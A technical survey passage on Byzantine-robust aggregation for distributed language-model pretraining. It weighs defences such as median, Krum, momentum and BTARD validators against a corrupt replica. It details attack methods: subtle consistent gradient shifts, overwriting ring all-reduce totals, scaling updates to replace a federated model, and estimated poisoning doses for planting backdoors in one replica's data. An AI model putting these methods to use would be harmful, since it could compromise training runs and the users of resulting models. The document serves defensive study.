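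If the workers' data differ systematically, no rule can remove the error completely. Allouah and colleagues prove that training with a robust rule reaches a point where the squared length of the honest gradient is at most

4κG² + (a term that shrinks as 1/T)

after T steps. G measures how much the workers' average gradients differ from one another. Hospitals that train a model together have a large G, because each has different patients. A developer that shuffles its text across replicas can keep G close to zero, and more steps then keep reducing the error. In this respect, a guarded cluster is much easier to defend than federated learning.

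The theorem assumes that workers compute exact gradients on all their data. In practice each batch is a small sample, so gradients differ even when G is zero. Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025), in *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, reduce these differences by giving each worker several overlapping portions of the data. Each worker sends one combination of its gradients. Honest workers then send more similar vectors, and the server applies any of the standard rules. Li and colleagues prove that the remaining error falls as the overlap increases. But a worker that holds eight portions instead of one has to compute eight gradients, which makes the method expensive for a developer whose main cost is computing.

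### Small errors repeated over time

An error that is harmless in one step can matter if the attacker repeats it. Suppose one bad worker in 128 shifts the average by 1/128 of the noise in one worker's gradient, always in the same direction. The random noise in the average is larger, at 1/√128 of one worker's noise, but it changes direction from step to step. Over T steps, its total therefore grows only as √T, while the attacker's total grows as T. The two are equal after 128 steps, and after 10,000 steps the attacker's shift is almost nine times as large as the accumulated noise. Honest gradients pull the model back once the shift raises the loss, but they cannot do so if the loss is flat in that direction.

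Early experiments showed that this can be effective when the attacker has many workers. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the corrupt workers made small, consistent changes that stayed within the normal variation between honest workers. The experiment used a seven-layer network with about a million parameters to classify the small colour images in CIFAR-10. The network reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of the workers corrupt, accuracy fell from that level by the following amounts.

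| Rule | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% |
| Bulyan | 52% |
| Krum | 66% |

The plain average did best because the honest workers diluted the shift. Krum did worst because it selects a single gradient, which gets full weight even if it is corrupt. With only 5% of the workers corrupt, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%. If one of 128 replicas is corrupt and its attack is subtle, Krum could therefore be worse than no defence, although a plain average remains vulnerable to the crude attack. In the same study, corrupt workers also planted backdoors in small image classifiers.

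Xie and colleagues attacked the direction of the update. Even if the aggregated update is guaranteed to lie within some distance of the true gradient, it can point the opposite way when the true gradient is short. In their example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. In experiments with 25 workers and a small CIFAR-10 network, this attack defeated the median with 12 malicious workers and Krum with 11.

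Those shares are close to the theoretical limits, so we can learn little from them about a lone attacker. With one bad value among 128, the median can't move further than the neighbouring honest values, which are normally very close together. The models in both studies are also tiny by today's standards, so the results are mainly useful for understanding why the early rules fell out of favour.

Karimireddy and colleagues then proved that the weakness is general. They considered every method that ignores which worker sent which gradient in earlier steps, which includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. For some bowl-shaped loss functions, such a method keeps an error of at least the order of

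δσ²/μ

however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of the honest gradients and μ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards. A flatter loss pulls the model back less, so the error is larger. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) bad workers after t steps, which is about 60 for a run of a million steps. It does not apply to one attacker in 128, and whether a lone worker can cause a lasting error in the same way is a question it leaves open.

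Momentum counters repeated errors. Each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

With momentum at β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients, and the variance between honest workers falls about tenfold. An error that always points the same way does not shrink, so it stands out once the noise is lower. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this with a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 25 workers, five of them malicious (11 in the inner-product attack). Momentum improved every aggregation rule they tried, and centered clipping with momentum came close to the result without attackers.

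Their convergence theorem for momentum does cover a lone attacker. Apart from constants, the average squared gradient after T steps is at most of the order of

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

With one bad worker, δ = 1/n, so the attacker only doubles the factor 1/n + δ, from 1/n to 2/n. Training would need about twice as many steps to reach the same bound. The developer can keep the same learning rate and momentum.

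This defence works only if the attacker stays on the same worker. If the bad workers could change at every step, a running average would not help identify them, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method could then converge fully. Li and colleagues assume changing attackers because they regard them as the strongest case. An intruder on one node of a private cluster is easier to handle, because the developer knows which machine sent each gradient and can add up that machine's deviations over thousands of steps.

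Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, instead reduce the noise by correcting each worker's gradient estimate as training proceeds. The number of communication rounds their method needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the target size of the gradient, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the momentum method once ε is small. But their theory assumes that each worker has a fixed dataset, and the required number of rounds rises with the dataset's size. This assumption fits poorly with pretraining, which typically reads most of its text only once or a few times.

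### AdamW and Muon

The theorems above concern gradient descent, with or without momentum or variance reduction, while Meta trained Llama 3 with AdamW. AdamW divides by √v, which caps how far an extreme gradient can move any parameter in one step but enlarges small errors in parameters whose gradients are usually tiny. A robust rule that limits the total error in the gradient therefore does not limit the error in the weights to the same degree, and the attacker can benefit by concentrating on parameters with small v.

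Muon, a newer optimizer, raises a similar difficulty. It treats a whole weight matrix at once and brings the strong and weak directions of the update to about the same size, so a small error in a weak direction can become a large part of the update. The momentum defence also needs a separate running average from each worker before the gradients are combined, whereas AdamW normally calculates its averages afterwards. A developer would therefore have to store an additional running average in every replica.

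### Convergence does not rule out a backdoor

These guarantees cover only the gradients that workers send to be combined, so no aggregation rule applies to the updated weights that a corrupt node then sends to the other replicas. A corrupt node's activations, however, affect its replica's gradient, so a robust rule limits their effect as it would any other error in that gradient.

The guarantees also have a narrow meaning. Allouah and colleagues call a method resilient if it finds a model for which

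‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ ε

where L is the average loss on the honest workers' data and θ is the model's weights. In plain terms, training has reached a place where the loss on honest data is nearly flat. That place need not be a good model, since a complicated loss function has many flat regions.

A backdoored model can fully satisfy the condition. Honest data almost never contains the trigger, so the model's response to it has almost no effect on L. A clean model and a backdoored one can have the same loss and the same near-zero gradient, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. Honest gradients also do little to correct the behaviour while the attacker is planting it, because they come from text without the trigger. A robust rule still limits how far one worker can push the weights at each step, but none of these theorems shows how small that push must be to keep a backdoor out. Karimireddy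 and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate kind of attack and describe them as an open challenge, especially where workers hold different data.

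## Cost measurements: running robust aggregation on a frontier-size model

Most of these theorems assume a trusted central server, which would have to receive an enormous amount of data for a model the size of Llama 3 405B.

If each gradient value takes up two bytes, as in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), whose experiments kept weights and gradients in a 16-bit format throughout, one replica's gradient is 405 billion × 2 bytes, or 810 gigabytes. The 128 replicas together produce about 104 terabytes at every step. Each server in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) has eight network links of 400 gigabits per second, so it can receive at most 400 gigabytes per second. One such server would need more than four minutes to collect the gradients for a single step, while the step itself should take less than eight seconds.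 Some systems send four bytes per value, which doubles the amount of data and the collection time.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) argues that sending all updates through a trusted server makes Byzantine-tolerant training infeasible for models with billions of parameters. The figures support this claim for that design. But robust aggregation may still be possible at this scale, because a robust rule doesn't need a central server.

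### How a ring all-reduce works

In a ring all-reduce, the workers sum the gradients themselves, without a server. Suppose workers A, B, C and D each cut their gradient into four equal pieces. For the first piece, A sends its numbers to B, B adds its own and sends the sum to C, and C adds its own and sends the sum to D. D then adds its numbers and holds the total for that piece. The other three pieces start at different workers and travel round the ring at the same time, so every link stays in use. After three rounds, each worker holds the total for one piece. In three more rounds, the totals travel round the ring until every worker has all four.

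With n workers, each one sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradient. Large runs use the method because this stays below twice the gradient's size however many workers join. In the Llama 3 layout, 128 workers, one from each replica, hold the same shard of the model. The gradient for one shard is 6.3 gigabytes, so each worker sends about 12.6 gigabytes per step. In the second half of Meta's version, workers circulate new weights instead of finished gradients, but the traffic is the same if weights also take two bytes each.

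The ring gives an attacker more control than one vote in 128. Suppose A, B and C have honest gradients of 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1 for some parameter, so D receives a running total of 3.0. An attacker who controls D can use this total to set the average to any value. For example, passing on −4 as the finished total makes the average −1.0. The proof that one worker can take over a plain average assumes that the attacker knows the honest gradients, but for this piece the running total is all the attacker needs. For pieces that reach D earlier, the attacker sees only a partial sum, but can still replace it and so erase what the earlier workers contributed.

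Recalculating D's gradient would not reveal this. Tampering in the second half is easier to detect. If D passes on a false version of a finished piece, the workers after D receive different numbers from the workers before it, so the developer can find the difference by comparing the replicas' weights.

### Splitting a median among the workers

The workers can also calculate a median without a server. Each worker cuts its gradient into 128 pieces and sends one piece directly to each member of its group, instead of passing running totals along. Every worker then holds all 128 values for each of about 25 million parameters. It calculates the median for each parameter and sends the results back to the other 127 workers. Each worker sends 6.3 gigabytes in each of these two exchanges, the same as in the ring.

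The table compares the methods. It is a calculation, not a measurement, and the times assume that the links run at full speed.

| Method | Data that one receiver takes in per step | Time at 400 gigabits per second per link |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted server collects all gradients | 104 terabytes, over eight links | 4.3 minutes |
| Every worker collects the full gradients of its 127 counterparts | 804 gigabytes | 16 seconds |
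| Ring all-reduce | 12.6 gigabytes | 0.25 seconds |
| Median, split among the workers | 12.6 gigabytes | 0.25 seconds |

Krum and similar rules, which compare whole gradients, can also work from pieces, because a squared distance is a sum over parameters:

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Σₖ ‖xᵢ[k] − xⱼ[k]‖²

Here xᵢ[k] is the k-th piece of replica i's gradient. With 128 replicas there are 8,128 pairs. Each of the 16,384 workers calculates its part of every pair's distance, and a small all-reduce adds up the parts. At eight bytes per distance, the all-reduce handles 65 kilobytes. Each worker does about 600 billion operations, which takes a current accelerator a fraction of a second. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design for federated learning. It splits the parameters among several servers, which run Krum or the trimmed mean on encrypted updates.

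Total traffic is therefore not the obstacle, but the developer would lose some efficiency in other ways.

With a split median, workers can no longer combine gradients on the way, so more data leaves each rack. Suppose a rack holds eight workers from one group. In a ring, neighbours can sit in the same rack, so only the last worker sends data out of it, about 13 gigabytes per step. With a split median, all eight send most of their pieces to other racks, about 95 gigabytes in total. Some network switches can cut a ring's traffic further by adding up gradients as they pass through, but a switch that only adds cannot calculate a median.

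Robust aggregation can also take more memory and time. According to *NEURON-Fabric* (2026), PyTorch groups gradients into buckets and sends them while the backward pass is still running. A median can still be computed during the backward pass, because workers can finish each bucket separately. Krum has to compare entire gradients before it can choose one, so each worker would have to store the pieces it has received until the backward pass ends. These total 6.3 gigabytes, about 8% of the memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

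Sorting also takes time. *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) reports that a 2017 gaming GPU took about 8 milliseconds to average up to 15 vectors of 10 million values each, and that the median was almost as fast. A worker in the Llama 3 layout would have about 21 times as many values to process. Scaled up, the median would take about 0.2 seconds per step on that chip if the time grew in proportion to the number of workers, and 1.4 seconds in the algorithm's worst case, where the time grows with the square of that number. Newer chips would be faster, but no one appears to have published a test at this size.

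Finally, the developer has to trust whichever worker calculates each piece. A corrupt worker could return any value for its 25 million parameters. This adds little risk in the Llama 3 layout, since that worker already updates those weights alone. Krum does create a new weakness, because it adds up the parts of each distance in a plain sum. A single corrupt worker could report false distances and influence which replica's gradient the whole run uses. Kasyap and colleagues list similar abuses by a compromised aggregator, such as dropping honest updates or giving some workers extra weight. Their protocol lets participants verify the result if at least one server is honest.

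### Measured slowdowns

Published measurements come from much smaller systems, most of which used a central server. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on 19 workers and one trusted server, all without GPUs. Training to half of ordinary TensorFlow's final accuracy took 19% longer than with TensorFlow when the server used Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring gradients, and 43% longer with Bulyan. Their framework was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging, so the robust rules account for only part of the difference.

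Aggregation took 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. Damaskinos and colleagues expect these shares to fall for larger models, because each worker spends longer calculating its gradient. But aggregation took longer with more workers, since the number of distances between gradients grows with the square of the number of workers.

Guerraoui and colleagues compared several designs with ordinary TensorFlow and PyTorch on models with up to 129 million parameters. They found the following slowdowns when there was no attack.

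| Design | On CPUs | On GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server, some workers malicious | 69–492% | 5–219% |
| Several servers, some servers and workers malicious | 88–544% | 14–292% |
| No server, every machine collects all gradients | 161–1,135% | 24–429% |
| Several servers, protection against server crashes only | 83–537% | 7–286% |

Communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead and the robust rules for about 11%. The crash-tolerant design, which uses plain averaging, added more overhead than the design that protects against malicious workers with a trusted server, because it has to send every gradient to several servers. The design without a server scaled badly because every machine requested full gradients from all the others, as in the second row of the earlier table.

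Another family of defences has several workers calculate the same gradient and takes a majority vote. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) explain in *ByzShield* that exact recovery from q malicious workers requires at least 2q + 1 copies of each calculation, so protecting against one would triple the amount of computation. Damaskinos and colleagues measured Draco, a system of this kind, and found it at least ten times slower than the systems based on TensorFlow.

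Protection against broken connections slows training far less. *R2CC* (2025) describes an all-reduce that keeps working after a network failure by rerouting data. The system slowed the training of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters by 0.24%, but it does not protect against a worker that sends wrong numbers on time.

### BTARD: clipping, checks and random validators

Gorbunov and colleagues designed BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), a protocol that avoids the central server. It uses the splitting described above, which they call butterfly all-reduce, but replaces the median with centered clipping, which limits how far any one worker's piece can pull the result. The workers repeat the clipping until the result stops changing.

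Clipping doesn't stop small errors repeated over many steps, so BTARD also chooses a few workers at random after each step to act as validators. A validator skips its own next gradient and recalculates another worker's last one. It can do this because all workers can read the whole dataset, and a public random seed determines which examples each one must use.

Each worker has to publish hashes of its gradient pieces before it sends them, so it can't change them later. If a validator reports a mismatch, all the other workers repeat the calculation and ban either the validator or the accused worker, whichever was wrong, which discourages false accusations. The workers choose the validators with a shared random number that no one can predict or control. Each worker publishes the hash of a secret random string and reveals the string only after all the hashes are out. The workers then combine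 the strings to get the shared number.

An attacker could also calculate an honest gradient and then falsify the piece it combines for the others. BTARD detects this with an equation that the correct result x must satisfy:

Σᵢ (gᵢ − x) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − x‖) = 0

Here gᵢ is worker i's version of the piece and τ is the clipping limit. The clipped differences between the workers' pieces and the result sum to zero. To test this without collecting all the pieces again, the workers draw a random direction z, and each publishes a single number, the inner product of its clipped difference with z. These numbers must sum to zero. The worker that combined the piece must publish a hash of its result before it learns z, so it can't choose an error that the test would miss. Accomplices could publish false numbers to make the sum zero, but the validators check those numbers too.

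Each worker sends data on the order of d + n², where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of replicas. With 128 replicas, the n² term is about 16,000 values of 32 bytes each, or half a megabyte, which is negligible next to gigabytes of gradients.

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them malicious. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough against every attack they tried except the subtle one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, or an eighth of the computing power. The protocol usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

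The next experiment was pretraining ALBERT-large, a language model with about 18 million parameters, on 16 machines with one GPU each. Without attacks, the loss with BTARD was at most 1.3% higher than with an ordinary all-reduce. Clipping took less than a second of a 28.6-second step even on a CPU, which is under 3% of the step without attacks and under 4% during an attack. In a test with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, BTARD banned all the attackers within 100 to 150 steps.

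These percentages would not carry over directly to a frontier run. Steps took almost half a minute, mainly because the network was slow, so the clipping time looked small by comparison. A worker in the Llama 3 layout would have to clip about 175 times as many values in a step of less than eight seconds, though on a much faster chip.

A developer who expects one corrupt node needs less protection than these tests provided. If one replica in 128 acted as validator at each step, the checks would use 0.8% of the computing power, and a replica that cheated at every step would first be checked after about 128 steps on average. Comparing hashes only works if both machines produce results identical to the last bit.

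BTARD also fits the Llama 3 layout imperfectly. It assumes each worker holds a complete model, so it would ban a whole replica of 16 servers, and engineers would have to find the corrupt one. BTARD also has every worker calculate the weight update for the entire model, whereas Meta had each worker update a small part and share the result. BTARD's checks cover the combined gradient but not those shared weights. Keeping the full optimizer state on every replica would close this gap, but it would take up about 25 gigabytes on each 80-gigabyte GPU, assuming four bytes per number.

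### Losing part of the batch

A robust rule can slow training even if it takes no time to run. Averaging the gradients from n replicas cuts the noise variance from σ² to σ²/n, which is why developers use large batches. A rule that ignores some honest gradients loses part of this benefit, so the model needs more steps or a larger batch to make the same progress.

How much computing power robust aggregation wastes depends on the rule. Krum returns a single gradient, so it wastes the work of the other 127 replicas. The median of n values has a variance of about πσ²/(2n) if the noise is normally distributed, so 128 replicas reduce noise only as much as 81 would under plain averaging. In effect, this wastes more than a third of the computing power. Other rules waste much less if they only have to tolerate one bad replica. A trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values wastes less than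 2%. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that Multi-Krum can safely average up to n − f − 2 gradients, which is 125 out of 128 when f = 1.

In these experiments, the median performed poorly when each worker had little data. Damaskinos and colleagues found that it matched the accuracy of plain averaging in no more updates with 250 images per worker, but never matched it with 20. Gorbunov and colleagues gave each worker eight images, and the median failed to converge even without an attack. BTARD's clipping changed the final accuracy by between −0.6% and +0.1%. Guerraoui and colleagues saw accuracy fall by up to 10% in some of their designs, which they attribute partly to servers whose copies of the model had drifted apart.

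A replica in a large language model run processes thousands of tokens per step, which should make the median more accurate. But tokens from the same document resemble one another, so they reduce noise less than the same number of independent examples would. None of these experiments shows whether the median would be accurate enough for such a run.

### Tests on language models and use at the frontier

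Studies from 2026 have moved from image classifiers to language models, but the models are still small. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) trained a 38-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a set of simple short stories. Each worker kept its own momentum, a robust rule combined the results, and Muon then calculated the update. Under attack, the model predicted text better than models trained with two forms of gradient descent and the same robust protocol.

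The result eases the worry that Muon might enlarge the small errors that a robust rule lets through. However, the guarantee that Malinovsky and colleagues prove still allows a lasting error when the workers' data differ. They also simulated the workers, so the experiments don't show how much overhead the method would add on a real network.

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tested larger models, with 0.5 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, on sorting texts by topic. Even the larger of the two is less than 1/300 the size of Llama 3 405B. All the experiments ran on one workstation with a single GPU, which can't reproduce the traffic between thousands of servers.

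No frontier developer is publicly known to use a robust aggregation rule in pretraining. Meta averaged the replicas' gradients in the Llama 3 run. ByteDance's system, tested on 16,384 GPUs, monitors for failures such as crashed network cards, hung drivers and lost GPUs. Public accounts are weak evidence that no developer uses robust aggregation, because a company may prefer not to describe its defences.

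Slower training is one plausible reason for the lack of interest. A rule that slowed the Llama 3 run by 1% would have used up the equivalent of about 160 GPUs for the whole run. The 19% slowdown that Damaskinos and colleagues measured for Multi-Krum would have used up more than 2,600.

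## Attack experiments: one data-parallel worker among many

Even without a robust aggregation rule, averaging the replicas' gradients protects against a corrupt replica by shrinking each one's contribution, and clipping does so by capping the norm of the average. Whether these protections can stop a backdoor depends on how much influence over the updates it takes to plant one and how long the model retains it.

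### Dilution and clipping

Suppose a run has 1,000 replicas, about eight times as many as the Llama 3 run. Suppose also that all honest gradients are identical and have length 1, and that clipping caps the average gradient at length 1. One corrupt replica sends a gradient that would train a backdoor into the model. This gradient is perpendicular to the honest ones, which is roughly true of a backdoor whose trigger never appears in honest text. The outcome depends on how long the attacker makes the corrupt gradient.

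| Length of the corrupt gradient | Length of the average before clipping | Honest part after clipping | Backdoor part after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

If the attacker's gradient has ordinary length, its push towards the backdoor is a thousandth of the push towards honest learning. The attacker can offset this by sending a gradient 1,000 times as long, but clipping then cuts both parts to 71%. An even longer gradient gains little, because the backdoor part can't exceed the clipping limit, while the honest part can shrink to a tenth. Clipping therefore limits the damage from one step, but it also discards much of that step's honest learning. One wasted step in a million doesn't matter, but an attacker who did this often would visibly slow the run.

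Very long gradients are also easy to notice. Every worker knows the length of the average gradient, because the software needs it for clipping, and a jump from 1 to 10 would probably raise an alarm. A single gradient 100 times too long barely changes the length of the average, and in a ring all-reduce the corrupt server would control the check on its own gradient. If workers sent pieces of their gradients directly to one another, as they would for a split median, the receiving machines could measure them. An attacker who expects such a check has to stay within the spread of the honest gradients, as the corrupt workers did in *A Little Is Enough*, and so can't make up for most of the dilution from averaging.

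AdamW also limits the attack by capping how far each parameter can move in one step. A lone replica therefore can't use its gradient to replace the whole model with another in a single step, as a participant in federated learning sometimes can.

### Backdoors in federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the server picks a random group of participants and adds the average of their weight changes to the model. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) gave an attacker control of one or a few participants. An attacker who simply trained on backdoored examples achieved little, because averaging cancelled most of the change and the rest soon faded from the joint model.

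The attacker succeeded by multiplying the change by 100, which undid the division in the average. If G is the joint model and X is the attacker's backdoored copy, the new joint model is roughly

G + (1/100) · 100 · (X − G) = X

because the honest changes nearly cancel once the model has almost converged. One participant could thus replace the joint model in a single round without reducing its accuracy on the normal task.

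Later studies focused on how long such a backdoor lasts. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) let one compromised device join a limited number of rounds and had the server clip every device's update. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the attackers keep adjusting the trigger as the model changed, so that honest updates would interfere less with the backdoor.

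| Study | Participants | Model | Attacker's part | Success | After the attacker left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, images | 100, of which 10 per round | 2.7 million parameters | one participant in one round | almost 100% | gradual decline |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, next-word prediction | 83,293, of which 100 per round | 10 million parameters | one participant in one round | almost 100% | a weak backdoor still worked after 20 rounds |
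| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000–8,000, usually 10 per round | up to 120 million parameters | one device in each of at least 40 rounds | 100% | below 50% after 11 rounds, or 67 for the durable version |
| Wang and colleagues | 200, of which 10 per round | small image and text classifiers | one client every ten rounds | 91% and 96% on two image sets | held for over 1,000 rounds in a separate test |

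Backdoors fade as honest participants keep training, because each honest update may push back some of the weights a backdoor depends on. Zhang and colleagues got the longer lifetime in the table by concentrating the backdoor in weights that honest updates seldom change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors resembling the honest participants' data tended to disappear sooner. Wang and colleagues' figure of 1,000 rounds comes from a test in which malicious clients took part for the first 400 rounds, so a backdoor from a single intervention may not last as long.

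They also tested clipping each client's update before averaging. On a ten-class image dataset, clipping cut the success rate of the attack with the enlarged update from 100% to 10%, about chance level. The attack with the adjusted trigger, which doesn't enlarge the update, still reached 99.75%. But the attackers controlled a quarter of the clients in these tests of defences.

### Differences from pretraining

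These experiments differ least from a frontier run in the attacker's share of the average. With 100 participants per round, one attacker supplies 1% of the average, close to the 0.8% each replica supplied in the Llama 3 run. In a run with 1,000 replicas, though, the attacker's share would be 0.1%.

The difference in training procedure matters more. A federated participant trains for several passes over its data before it sends its update, so an attacker can submit a finished backdoored model. A pretraining replica sends a gradient at every step, and clipping and AdamW then act on the averaged gradient. The attacker has to build the backdoor gradually while hundreds of honest replicas keep updating the same weights. The largest model tested also has less than 1/3,000 as many parameters as Llama 3 405B.

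Some differences from federated learning favour the attacker. Federated servers usually choose participants at random, whereas a cluster node takes part in every step. If it stayed compromised until pretraining ended, only post-training would be left to erode the backdoor. Other differences favour the developer. Shuffled text gives all replicas similar data, and Wang and colleagues found that Krum filtered out malicious updates better when clients' data were alike. Developers can also inspect individual gradients, while many federated systems hide each participant's update to protect privacy.

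*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the federated threat to language models. In its setting, organisations fine-tune a model together without a central server by exchanging adapters, small sets of extra weights, with their neighbours. When one malicious node poisoned its adapter, its neighbours' models refused an average of 48% to 63% of prompts containing the trigger. A filter that let each node reject suspicious adapters cut this to at most 2.2%. Here too, the attacker sends finished weights to a few neighbours instead of one gradient among hundreds.

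### How much poisoned text a model needs

A corrupt replica that correctly computes its gradient on poisoned text sends the same gradient an honest replica would send if that text were in the training data. Data-poisoning experiments therefore indicate how much a corrupt replica would have to contribute, and they use much larger models than the federated studies.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into as many as 260 billion tokens of clean text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

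Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning when they increased the clean data a hundredfold. This contradicted a common assumption, since earlier work had measured poison as a percentage of the data, which implied that poisoning a larger model would take proportionally more text.

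The backdoors could also fade. The team planted a backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model that made the model switch from English to German. Its success rate started near 100% and slowly fell during at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. The speed of the decline depended on how the team mixed the poisoned data into the batches, but they had too few cases to find a rule. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training, in which a developer turns the raw model into an assistant.

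In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens that included some poisoned data. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training that taught it to carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one attempt worked, which favors the attacker.

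When 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the largest model reached 92.7% with a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, but only 10.5% with a rare string that the attacker must insert into the input. Ordinary evaluations would have missed the backdoor, because the poisoned models almost never ran the command without the trigger, and after pretraining the largest ones averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

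With the natural trigger, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this. They trained all three models on the same amount of text, so the trend may partly reflect differences in the amount of data per parameter, which a developer would normally keep closer to constant.

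Lower doses were far less effective. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents, the backdoor barely survived post-training, with the rare string triggering it on 1.4% of prompts. A dose 20 times larger gave 0.8%, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference is probably noise.

The dose also depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is much simpler than following a hidden policy of stealing data, and that Souly's largest model was much smaller than frontier systems. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this caution in *SilentCall*. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they tried to plant a hidden malicious action in an agent that uses software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples,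 and backdoors became common only from about 1,000.

Near that threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with the same data but different seeds ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses differed by less than 0.007, so a developer watching the loss curve could not have told them apart.

### One replica's share of the dose

Suppose a run takes a million steps of eight seconds each and processes 10 million tokens per step on 1,000 replicas, so each replica handles 10,000 tokens per step. The 420,000 poisoned tokens that were enough for Souly's gibberish backdoor would equal one replica's data for 42 steps, or about six minutes of training.

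| Poisoned tokens | Steps of one replica | Time | Result in the original experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420,000 (Souly and colleagues) | 42 | 6 minutes | gibberish backdoor, not tested after post-training |
| 500,000 (Hu and colleagues, 0.0005%) | 50 | 7 minutes | 1.4% success after post-training |
| 100 million (Hu and colleagues, 0.1%) | 10,000 | 22 hours | 10.5% or 92.7%, depending on the trigger |

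If the same batch were split across 128 replicas, each would process about 78,000 tokens per step, so one replica would process 420,000 tokens in fewer than six steps. The poisoned text would exist only on the corrupt machine, so filters run on the stored dataset would not find it. To notice the substitution, a developer would have to recompute the replica's steps from its assigned text.

The numbers don't demonstrate a working attack, although they look alarming. Among other things, they assume that the attacker controls a whole replica. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can store the weights, gradients and optimizer state of at most about 40 billion parameters, with no room left for activations, so a replica of a larger model needs several servers. In the Llama 3 layout, most of a replica's 16 servers never handle text, so an attacker on one of them could not simply train on poisoned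 documents.

The estimate also extends Souly's finding far beyond the tested range. The hypothetical run would train on 10 trillion tokens, 38 times as many as the largest model in those experiments, and a poisoned document would have to affect the model from within a batch of 10 million tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as clean data grew in the experiments, but it may not do so indefinitely.

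Timing could also matter. Souly and colleagues scattered the 250 documents at random throughout training. In another experiment, they packed poison densely into batches, and the attack required more of it. They suspect that a model has to be trained on poison in a minimum number of separate steps. If so, 42 steps may be too few, even with the right total number of tokens. An attacker who spread the same text over 250 steps would still need only about half an hour.

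Hu's larger dose was 0.1% of the training data, which is exactly the share that one replica in 1,000 processes. If a behaviour needs that percentage to survive post-training, the attacker would have to feed the replica nothing but poison for the entire run. If it only needs a certain number of poisoned tokens, one day of poisoning would be enough. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text in every pretraining run, so their results don't show whether the percentage or the number of tokens matters.

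### False gradients and poisoned data

A corrupt replica can compute the correct gradient on poisoned text, or it can send a gradient that no text would produce. If such gradients are more effective than poisoned text, an attacker would need fewer steps than the dose studies suggest.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that the two kinds of attack are equally powerful under certain conditions. They consider federated learning in which each user has a personal model, and a penalty ties it to a shared one. They show that an attacker can move the shared model to a chosen target with false gradients that converge to a constant value if and only if some poisoned dataset would bring the shared model as close to that target as desired.

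The proof shows in two steps that poisoned data can replace false gradients. First, once a false gradient has converged, it has the same effect as a personal model that the attacker holds fixed at a particular point. Second, the attacker can keep a personal model near that point by supplying enough data that fits it, because under this learning method a user with enough consistent data is guaranteed to end up with the matching model.

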